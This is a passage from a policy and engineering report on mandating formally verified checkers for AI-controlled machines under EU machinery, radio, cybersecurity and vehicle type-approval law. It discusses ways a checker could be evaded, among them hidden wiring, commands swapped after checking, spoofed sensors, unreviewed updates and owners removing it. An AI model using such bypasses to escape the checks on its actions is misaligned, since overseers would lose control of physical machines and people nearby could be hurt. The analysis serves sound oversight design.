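Fitting a checker could even reduce outside scrutiny. Suppose a robot relies on a neural network to avoid hitting people. Because the network performs a safety function, a notified body must examine it. The manufacturer could add a conventional checker to perform that function instead, argue that the network no longer does, and return to self-declaration. This gives manufacturers a reason to fit checkers, but nobody outside the company would confirm that the checkers work.

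### Software locks in the Radio Equipment Directive

The closest thing in EU law to a proof-checking requirement is a dormant provision about radio software. *Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Radio Equipment Directive, covers everything that communicates by radio, including a robot with Wi-Fi. Article 3(3)(i) would require such equipment to accept software only where "the compliance of the combination of the radio equipment and software has been demonstrated". This wording is quoted in *EU Radio Lockdown Directive* by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns against the provision.

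A manufacturer would demonstrate compliance before the software was loaded, as in proof-carrying code, but through the paperwork of a conformity assessment rather than a proof evaluated by the device. The device would then recognise approved software, typically by its electronic signature, and would not check individual actions once the software was running.

Article 3(3)(i) has no effect until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, naming the classes of equipment it covers. An undated European Commission consultation paper states that no such act had been adopted after two years of work with an expert group. In April 2025 the Commission tried again with a call for evidence, *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2025), which planned a delegated regulation for the second quarter of 2026. Europalov's *Radiodirektivets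 krav til anvendelse på rekonfigurerbare radiosystemer* (2025), an entry in a Norwegian tracker of EU law, lists the regulation as still in preparation. The Commission appears to have missed its target, which would mean the provision has never applied to any device in the twelve years since it became law.

The Commission moved faster on three neighbouring provisions, covering network protection, privacy and fraud, which it activated in 2022. The European Union will repeal them when the broader Cyber Resilience Act takes over. Software locks are more controversial. According to IARU Region 1's *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2026), a response from radio amateurs, the Commission was considering four options: no new rules, mandatory locks, a duty to publish which combinations of hardware and software comply, or both the locks and the duty to publish.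 The amateurs preferred no new rules because their licences already limit frequency and power. Bitkom, a German industry association, also thought existing measures were sufficient.

FSFE objects that locks would let manufacturers decide what software people can run on their own devices. A small router maker could not certify every version of every free operating system, and a large one would have little reason to certify new firmware for a model it no longer supports. FSFE also cites a study by the lawyer Till Jaeger, who found the provision incompatible with several widely used free software licences. Proof-carrying firmware would largely answer the first objection, as it would for American routers. It might not resolve the licence conflict, because a checker would still refuse some modified programs.

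Even if the European Commission activated Article 3(3)(i), it could not use the provision for general control of robots. The Commission acknowledges that a delegated act cannot go beyond the scope of the Directive, whose basic requirements are safety, freedom from interference and efficient use of the radio spectrum. The safety requirement gives the Commission more latitude than the FCC has, but a robot arm's movements fall mainly under machinery law.

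### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

Several of the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements would help protect a checker. Under the heading "protection against corruption", safety-critical software and data must have adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A log of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale must cover five years. An inspector could use these records to find out whether someone had replaced the checker.

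The Regulation also contains something close to a specification. Control systems that learn (those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour") must not make a machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". An engineer could express a movement space as a set of coordinates and require a proof that each planned movement stays inside it. The Regulation does not prescribe a method, so a manufacturer can instead use a physical barrier, a speed limiter or ordinary testing.

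Inspectors would have better access to the software than their counterparts at the FCC, which has stopped asking for source code. National authorities can demand source code in the technical documentation if they need it to check compliance.

These provisions have a limit that matters for the dangers Tegmark and Omohundro describe. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but the owner of a machine is not a third party. The drafters therefore did not have in mind a company that sabotages the checker in its own robot.

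The other limit is distance. The Regulation's terms centre on the danger zone "within and/or around machinery", while a virus made in a DNA synthesizer could kill people on another continent. One sentence might apply more widely, because it requires that the products created during a machine's use "shall not endanger the health and safety of persons". But the next sentence is about filling and draining fluids, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of leaks and fumes. Manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this means misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour", a definition that a regulator would have trouble applying to a terrorist's plan.

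#### Safety functions that use machine learning

When a notified body assesses a learned safety system built into a machine, it examines only that system.

The EU's AI Act would have added further duties, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts by August 2028.

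Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation criticised this delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake, leaving no record of the cause. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. Their argument is fair for data quality and bias, but the forklift example is less convincing because the Regulation requires a notified body to assess such a braking system. It also requires learning machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

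Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until the new requirements arrive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. A standard could therefore explain how to meet a proof-checking requirement, but the requirement itself would have to come from law.

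#### Machines for the owner's own use

Unlike most product law, the Machinery Regulation defines a manufacturer to include anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A pharmaceutical company that builds a robot for its own laboratory must assess it, declare conformity and attach the CE mark, even if it never sells the robot. A checker requirement in this Regulation would cover that robot too, at least in law.

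But the Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A pipetting robot from a catalogue should remain covered because it is not specially designed for one laboratory's research, and so should a permanent installation, because it is not temporary. A rig that researchers build for a single project and then dismantle is exempt. This exemption is reasonable for worker safety, because the people at risk are few and expert, but it is a serious gap for a rule against dangerous biology, because a malicious group might want just such a rig.

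The Regulation also excludes weapons, machines designed for military or police purposes, and road vehicles, which have their own approval system.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies in full from 11 December 2027. It sorts products into classes, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026), an article on an independent guide to the Act, explains the consequences:

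| Class | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Default | Self-assessment is enough |
| Important, Class I | Self-assessment if the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards or a certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, Class II | Outside assessment always |
| Critical | Strictest treatment, possibly a European cybersecurity certificate |

Ordinary industrial controllers are in the default class, so their manufacturers may self-assess. The list reproduced by Springlex (2024) puts tamper-resistant microcontrollers in Class II, alongside firewalls. The Commission's original proposal of September 2022 was much stricter on controllers. It put them in Class I, or in Class II if they were intended for essential services such as electricity supply, and robot controllers in Class II. The final Act dropped these entries.

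*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that a product's class depends on its "core functionality", so a controller does not move up to Class II because it contains a tamper-resistant chip. An outside assessor would examine the chip that protects a checker, but nobody outside the company would have to examine whether the finished machine can move without using the checker. A requirement on finished equipment needs outside assessment of the machine rather than the chip.

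The classes reflect cybersecurity risk, not the physical damage a machine can do. Baby monitors and smart door locks count as important products, so they face stricter rules than a controller in a chemical plant.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover the pharmaceutical company's home-built robot, although the Machinery Regulation does. It also excludes free software that its developers do not monetise, and products that a public body develops or modifies solely for its own use. Vehicles, medical devices and certified aviation equipment have separate rules.

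#### Notified bodies and standards in late 2026

The EU is still building the system that will assess these products. The rules for appointing notified bodies under the Act took effect on 11 June 2026, but on 26 June cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the Commission's database listed none. Member states are supposed to "strive" to have enough of them by 11 December 2026, a year before the Act applies in full. Some companies that already assess radio equipment have announced plans to assess products under the Act too.

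Standards are late as well. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August 2026 that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had put 17 draft standards into its approval process. The first finished standard appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles for secure design. Detailed standards for particular products will follow, and more than 30 standards are in development. The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* schedules further standards for 30 October 2027, which leaves manufacturers six weeks before the Act applies.

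Delays in the two systems make each other worse. A Class I manufacturer with no suitable standard has to use a notified body, so late standards send more companies to assessors who may not exist yet. A proof-checking requirement would start with less expertise to build on, since engineers know far more about testing firewalls than about testing proof checkers. The EU would have to train assessors and write specifications before the requirement took effect, or the requirement would block sales of safe machines along with dangerous ones.

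The Act's reporting rules already apply, including to products sold earlier. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, as Hogan Lovells explains. This would help authorities learn about remote attacks on checkers. But the Act counts a flaw as exploited only if someone uses it without the system owner's permission. If a laboratory found a way around its own checker and shared the method with others, the manufacturer would not have to report it as an exploited flaw.

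### When a change requires a new assessment

EU law calls a change that requires a new assessment a "substantial modification". The Machinery Regulation sets a demanding test for such changes. The change can be physical or digital, but it must come after the machine is sold or first used, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. That hazard or risk must require either extra guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

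If a factory deletes the checker from a robot arm so that the arm can work faster, the deletion is probably a substantial modification, because the manufacturer did not plan it, it raises the risk of injury, and making the arm safe again would mean adding a protective device and altering the control system. The factory would then legally become the manufacturer, and would have to assess the arm again and declare that it conforms. The FCC's present rules would not cover the same deletion.

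Suppose the robot's maker replaces the AI model behind the checker. If the maker planned for such updates, they are not substantial modifications, and the checker can stay as it is. However, the maker could also plan for updates to the checker itself, and a bad update might then avoid a new assessment. The maker would still be responsible for a machine that failed to meet the essential requirements, but authorities might discover the failure only after an accident.

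A non-professional who substantially modifies a machine for their own use does not become its manufacturer. The other two laws are even more lenient. The European Commission explains that, under the Radio Equipment Directive, new software triggers a new assessment only if it changes the equipment significantly and someone then supplies it on the EU market. A user's changes for personal use do not count. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a change as substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. An outsider who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties only if they supply the modified product to others.

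### What the EU would have to write

No single country could require checkers on its own. Member states may not block machines that comply with the Machinery Regulation for reasons the Regulation already covers, and the Cyber Resilience Act also bars them from adding cybersecurity requirements for selling a product. But the Act does let any buyer, public or private, demand more in its own purchasing. A health ministry could therefore buy only DNA synthesizers with checkers, which would create a market for checkers before any law required them.

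The Machinery Regulation is the best place for a general duty, because it deals with physical harm and covers machines built for the owner's use. The Commission's forthcoming AI requirements concern AI systems classed as high-risk, which in machinery means AI that serves as a safety component, so they would not cover an AI that only plans a robot's work. Parliament and the Council of member states would therefore probably have to amend the Regulation themselves to add the duty.

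The central sentence of the law could be short: *a listed machine shall carry out a listed action only after its checker has verified a proof that the action meets the applicable specification*. The supporting provisions would be harder to write. They would have to name the machines and actions, define a checker and a proof, and require that commands reach the motors, pumps or valves only through the checker. Harmonised standards could contain the specifications, and common specifications could replace them if the standards committees failed to agree. For DNA synthesizers, the law would also have to extend the Regulation's purpose to cover deliberate misuse and victims far from the machine.

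Outside examination would be easier to add. The Commission can already move categories of machinery into Part A of Annex I by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, a period either can extend by two more. It must consider how severe the possible harm is, whether it is reversible, and how many people it could affect, all of which favour including a DNA synthesizer. But it must also consider past injuries and at least four years of accident data, which don't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. The Commission may use other relevant information, so the missing data would make inclusion harder but not impossible. The new entry should name built-in checkers because of the gap in the present list.

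The exclusion for temporary research machinery would have to end for machines capable of a listed action. The definition of substantial modification would also need a new sentence requiring a new assessment after any change to the checker, its specification or its connection to the actuators, even if the manufacturer planned the change. Urgent security repairs would need a faster procedure, while changes to the AI behind the checker could still be made without reassessment.

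Finally, the text would need a starting date and a rule for older machines. When the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, member states must still allow the sale of machines that were lawfully on the market before then. If the EU treated checkers the same way, every DNA synthesizer already in a laboratory could keep running without one. Covering those synthesizers would require a separate duty on their owners.

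## What could vehicle type approval reach?

Road vehicles fall outside the Machinery Regulation because they have their own, stricter approval system. An approval authority examines every mass-produced design before sale and stays involved when the manufacturer changes important software. This system would suit a proof-checking requirement better than the FCC's rules or CE marking. But it covers only road vehicles, and the newest rules on automated driving define safety in terms that a checker could not evaluate.

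### From application to recall

Under the EU's framework law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, approval of a mass-produced car works as follows:

1. **Application.** The manufacturer applies to one national approval authority and supplies a file describing the vehicle type.
2. **Testing.** A technical service, often a private testing company that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles or witnesses the manufacturer's own tests.
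3. **Approval.** The authority studies the results, checks that the factory can build matching vehicles, and issues a type-approval certificate.
4. **Production.** The manufacturer supplies a certificate of conformity with each car, which the buyer needs to register it. The authority keeps checking that new cars match the approved type. This is called conformity of production.
5. **Recall.** If cars on the road turn out to be dangerous or don't match the approval, authorities can order the manufacturer to repair or recall them. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

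Approval of the whole car depends on many smaller approvals, such as those for brakes, lights and seats. A table in an amendment published by the Council of the European Union lists them for each vehicle category. Some entries always apply, and others apply only if the manufacturer fits a particular system. A checker rule could be a conditional entry that applies only to cars with automated driving.

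Many of the smaller approvals come from UN regulations under a 1958 treaty. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has a similar sequence of application, approval, technical requirements and rules for later modifications. UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, but countries such as Japan also take part in its vehicle work. A country that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals other countries grant under it.

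Mutual recognition would spare manufacturers from having a checker examined in every country where they sell cars. It would also require other countries to accept the approvals of the least careful authority. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records an exchange about the new automated driving rules. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also bind authorities that only receive an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that it would bind only those that grant one.

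### Self-certification in the United States

No American authority approves a car's design before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. NHTSA can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, but only after the cars have reached the market.

The United States cooperates with other countries through a second treaty, from 1998, which produces shared technical texts called global technical regulations, but these don't take effect automatically. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start its own process for adopting a new text, and a country that decides it cannot adopt it explains why in writing. A proof-checking requirement could therefore have the same wording in Europe and America, but an examiner would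 study the checker before sale only in Europe.

American law does favour formal specifications in one respect. It requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, and few rules are more objective than one a computer can evaluate. NHTSA could require a car's drive controller to refuse any acceleration command without a valid proof, then test this by buying the car and sending it commands that lack one. But a car that refuses a thousand such commands may still have a bypass that the testers didn't find.

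### Software updates

Two UN regulations extended vehicle approval to software in 2021, and the EU has required both for all new cars since July 2024.

Under UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, an authority first audits the manufacturer's procedures for finding and fixing security risks, known as its cybersecurity management system, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protections. An annex lists threats to consider, including forged satellite-positioning signals, corrupted updates, and falsified speed or mileage data. Owners are usually the ones who gain from falsified mileage, so the drafters had dishonest owners in mind as well as outside attackers, whereas the Machinery Regulation's wording refers to malicious third parties. However, Regulation 155 sets no measurable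 level of resistance that a car must reach.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. It requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its update procedures too, and to protect the authenticity and integrity of each update. It also introduced the RX software identification number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation under which the authority approved the software, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. Inspectors can read the RXSWIN from the car and compare it with the approval records.

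Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved, and record the answer. The manufacturer can release a new music app without asking anyone, because it affects nothing the authority approved. If an update does affect something approved, as new steering software might, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept that the car still complies or demand a further assessment and test report. If the change leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, the identification number also changes.

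A regulation on checkers could use this procedure almost as it stands. The checker and its specification would have their own identification number, and the manufacturer would submit any change to either to the authority, even one planned from the start. That would close the Machinery Regulation's gap for planned updates. But the manufacturer would still be the first to judge whether an update matters, and the number would show which version should be in the car without proving that the code is unaltered.

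Updating the AI itself is a heavier burden. Under a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment and then a controlled update under Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage their AI, partly to avoid re-approving every new model, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A checker could serve the same purpose by limiting what a bad model could do on the road, whereas the Dutch approach relies on the company's procedures to keep such a model off the road.

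### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty and leads to type approval with mutual recognition. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained.

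Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object.

The rules apply to an automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer first describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive, including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather and light. The manufacturer then has to satisfy the authority in four areas.

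The company needs a **safety management system**, a set of procedures for managing safety from the driving system's development through its use on the road, and must submit those procedures to audits. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, already asks for a certificate for such a system under an earlier EU law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists the certificate as a precondition for approving small production runs of fully automated vehicles.

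A **safety case** is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle will stop for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The argument might be that the sensors detect people at 40 metres and that the shuttle can stop within 25. The evidence would be measurements of both distances in rain, at night and with worn brakes. An assessor can challenge any of these steps, for example by asking about a child hidden behind a parked van.

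**Testing.** The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads because no single method is sufficient, as the lawyer Ben Gardner explains (*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026). It must also show that its simulations are credible. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. The authority can run its own tests to confirm the results. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April, the assessor could choose these tests based on the claims in the safety case, and some could be virtual.

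After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how the vehicles perform in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

### Why the drafters preferred argument to pass marks

In March 2026 Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the global version. That draft requires, among other things, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to objects relevant to the driving task.

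The main reason is probably that nobody can list everything that can happen on a road. A car could pass fifty standard tests and still fail to avoid a mattress in the fast lane. Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to design for the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. The drafters wanted rules that would suit different technologies and work in countries with different approval systems, and a safety case is easier to adapt than a table of numbers. Carmakers and their suppliers welcomed the result, which is reason for slight suspicion, since flexible rules are also easier to satisfy.

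Some evidence supports that suspicion. In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The official guidance on interpreting the rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and argued that experience on the road will be the true test.

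Black-box AI is harder to assess. Japan has asked the drafters to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. It is concerned that assessors can see little of how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants a regulator to demand a formal proof that a car drives safely. Specialists from many countries worked on these rules for about a decade and did not produce a numerical definition of safe driving, let alone one that a machine could check. They may have chosen not to go as far as they could, because flexibility was one of their aims. But a regulator who asked for that proof today would first have to write the specification alone.

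Formal proof can still contribute to a safety case. The new rules don't prescribe any technology, so a manufacturer could support the claim "this shuttle never exceeds 50 km/h" with a proof, and support the proof's assumptions about sensors and brakes with ordinary tests. A regulator could start by requiring such proofs for a few narrow claims.

### Which rules could a checker enforce?

Vehicle regulation has already produced at least one rule precise enough for a checker. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and its original text was very restrictive. The introduction reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, limits the system to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In this simple setting, the drafters could say exactly when a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts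 in front of it. The car must do so if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

and the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Here v is the difference in speed. The formula assumes that the car reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car is 10 m/s faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. With less time than that, the rule accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

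Three other properties look suitable for a proof-checking requirement.

A fixed speed cap is perhaps the simplest. Let v be the measured speed, e the largest possible error in the measurement, a the highest acceleration the command could cause, and T the time until the next check. The checker permits the command only with a proof that

v + e + aT ≤ V

where V is the cap. Suppose the cap is 16.7 m/s (about 60 km/h), the car measures 16.4 m/s with an error of up to 0.1, and the checker runs ten times a second. It can then allow an acceleration of up to 2 m/s². On a steep hill gravity adds to a, so the checker also needs the power to brake. Obeying the posted speed limit is much harder, because the car has to read signs or rely on a map, and either can be wrong.

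Authenticated updates need no sensors. The specification requires the car to install software only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer and is newer than the installed version. It needs an exception for failed updates, since Regulation 156 requires the car to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. Engineers could prove once that the small program installing updates always follows this rule. The proof would not show that the new software is safe, or that nobody has stolen the manufacturer's signing key.

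A geographic limit is feasible but depends more on the outside world. The car must be able to stop before the boundary, so its distance from the boundary must be at least

e + vT + v²/2b

where e is now the largest error in position and b is the braking rate. At 15 m/s, with an error of 5 metres, a check every tenth of a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car must begin to stop 44 metres before the boundary. If an attacker forges the satellite signal, the proof will be valid and the car may still be in the wrong city. Stopping at the boundary can also be dangerous, for instance in a tunnel, so the safety case would need a separate argument about where the car may stop.

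Most of what people mean by safe driving is beyond this method. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Even what the car should respond to is in dispute. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to continue the discussion in July.

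The duty not to cause a collision has a further problem, because a checker has to decide before the car moves and people usually establish causes afterwards. For example, under a proposal from the engineering society SAE International, described by GlobalAutoRegs, a collision during testing would lead to a root-cause analysis, and the manufacturer would have to fix whatever in the system had contributed.

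Measurable warning signs don't solve this either. The European Commission compared two of them on data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. That is useful for monitoring a fleet, but a checker that relied on it would either interrupt a lot of normal driving or let many crashes happen.

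### Approving the checker as a separate part

Tyres and lights can get their own approvals, which carmakers then rely on. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency are considering whether a complete automated driving system could also be approved on its own, as a "separate technical unit". A supplier could then have its system assessed once instead of separately for every model of car. They also see disadvantages in that the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, the two companies might withhold information from each other, and it could be unclear which was legally responsible.

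A checker would be a better candidate than a complete driving system because it does much less. One authority could approve a checker for speed caps, and many carmakers could buy it. The checker would still need validation in the vehicle, as under the British proposal, to confirm that the carmaker's AI cannot bypass it to control the motor or the brakes.

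## What would an examiner have to verify?

Under any approval regime, the examiner would have to accept six separate claims about the machine. Mathematical proof can establish that the checker's code is correct and help show that nothing bypasses the checker. Everything else depends on tests, inspection and judgement.

| Claim | Best evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's code is correct | Machine-checked proof | Whether the processor behaves as the proof assumes |
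| The specification says what its writers meant | Expert review, plus a search for counterexamples | Cases nobody thought of |
| Nothing reaches the actuator without passing the checker | Proof for the software, inspection for wires, ports and manual controls | Hidden connections |
| The sensor readings are true | Tests | Conditions outside the tests, and deliberate deception |
| The hardware resists tampering | Attempted attacks by specialists | Attackers with more skill, time or money |
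| Every unit matches the sample | Factory audits, spot checks, cryptographic identification of the software | Units nobody opened |

Ciliberto and colleagues have drawn up a similar list for software agents, labeling each assumption as proved, as the responsibility of a named party, as a risk reduced by tests and monitoring, or as a risk everyone knowingly accepts. A type-approval certificate could carry the same labels. A buyer of a "formally verified" robot would then see that the verification covered a few hundred lines of code and not the laser scanner.

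### The checker and its specification

The best evidence on proving code correct comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification. Student projects and work on a second type of processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof team found another 144. Most were simple mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A checker that had only passed its tests could easily contain similar mistakes.

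An examiner can run such a proof through an independent proof checker instead of reading it, which for seL4 would mean reading about 200,000 lines. The examiner should then study the theorem and its assumptions, spending most of the time on the assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked. According to the seL4 project's page on certification, the proofs now extend to the binary, the instructions the processor runs, so an examiner no longer has to trust the compiler. The proofs still assume that the hardware works.

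No proof can show that the specification is what people wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave this step to humans, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. Experts also make many mistakes in specifications. During the first stage of their proof, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the top-level specification and 200 to a more detailed one, and around half of these fixed faults in the design.

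Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent can obey every clause and still book a useless trip. They suggest an AI "formalizer" that drafts the rules, explains them in ordinary language and searches for permitted outcomes that nobody would want. For a robot, it might show the examiner an arm that keeps its distance from people but drops a load on them. An examiner can judge such a case without reading formal logic. But the search can only find outcomes that the model can represent, so it would miss this one if the model didn't include falling objects.

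An examiner would have to check the equipment's settings as well as its rules, because even a formally verified lock opens for anyone who guesses a weak code. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

### Bypasses, tampering and production

Complete mediation, an old principle in computer security, requires every access to a protected object to go through a check. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this principle, but they point out that even a perfect checker gives no protection if software can replace a command after the checker has accepted the proof and before the command runs. Inside the computer, engineers can prove that the AI cannot do this, because a verified kernel can keep the AI's memory separate from the checker's.

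On a robot, the examiner must also look outside the processor for ways to control the arm that bypass the checker. These may include a service port, a hand-held control unit, or a second cable to the motor drive, and finding them requires reading the circuit diagram and opening the robot. Designers could make the job easier by using a motor drive that accepts only commands signed by the checker. The examiner would then have one component to study in detail, although someone could still replace the drive.

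Tamper resistance cannot be proved the way correctness can. If a laboratory fails to break into the enclosure in six weeks, the examiner learns only that an attacker needs more than six weeks or a better method. The Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating product security, reflects this. The seL4 project explains that formal methods belong to one of the standard's six classes of evidence, product development. The others include testing, life-cycle support and vulnerability assessment.

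Checking that each unit matches the sample partly means checking its software, and remote attestation can help. In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues use this to let both parties to a contract confirm which program enforces it. An authority could use it to check the software on every robot in the field. The fingerprint would not reveal a scanner mounted at the wrong angle or a cheaper brake, so the authority would also need factory audits like those in vehicle type approval.

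### A robot arm beside a person

Consider a rule that lets a robot arm move only if its stopping distance is less than the distance d to the nearest person:

vT + v²/(2a) < d

Here v is the arm's speed, T is the delay before the brakes engage, and a is the braking rate. With v = 1 m/s, T = 0.1 s and a = 5 m/s², the arm travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and another 0.1 m while braking, so the stopping distance is 0.2 m.

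The check takes only a few multiplications, a division and a comparison, which a cheap microcontroller can repeat thousands of times a second. The checker can evaluate the rule itself, without a proof from the AI. A proof becomes useful when the answer requires a search, for example to show that no part of a six-jointed arm will hit anything along a complicated path.

Safety then depends on the accuracy of d, the distance the scanner reports. If the scanner reports 0.5 m when the person is 0.15 m away, a checker that works exactly as proven will still permit the movement, and the arm will hit the person.

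Engineers can allow for small errors by subtracting the largest one from the reading. If the scanner is accurate to 5 cm, the arm needs a reading above 0.25 m. This works only if the scanner detects the person. When someone is behind a cabinet, or wears a dark sleeve that reflects too little laser light, the scanner may report the distance to the wall behind them. Cryptographic signatures, which Jackson and colleagues used for their model car, don't solve this. They show that a reading came from the sensor but not that it is true, so a scanner with tape over its lens would still produce validly signed readings.

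The rule also wrongly assumes that the person is standing still. The arm needs T + v/a = 0.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time. The safe distance is therefore 0.68 m, more than three times the original figure. If worn brakes halve the braking rate, it rises to 1.1 m. A checker could provably enforce the 0.2 m rule and still be dangerous. The remedy is to keep a margin for the largest change that could happen during the action, similar to one that Ciliberto and colleagues describe for quantities that change at a limited rate.

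Verifying d would take many trials. If a laboratory runs n independent trials without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials, with people in different clothes, postures and lighting. At that rate, an arm that encounters people 100 times a day could still fail about once every 100 days. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and only if nobody is trying to fool the scanner.

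If a robot arm used a camera and a neural network to recognise people, verification would be harder because the examiner would have to trust the network. The designer can avoid relying on the network by making the arm treat every unexpected object as a person. The arm would then stop for boxes and trolleys too, and its owner would have to accept the lost time.

### What verification and evaluation have cost

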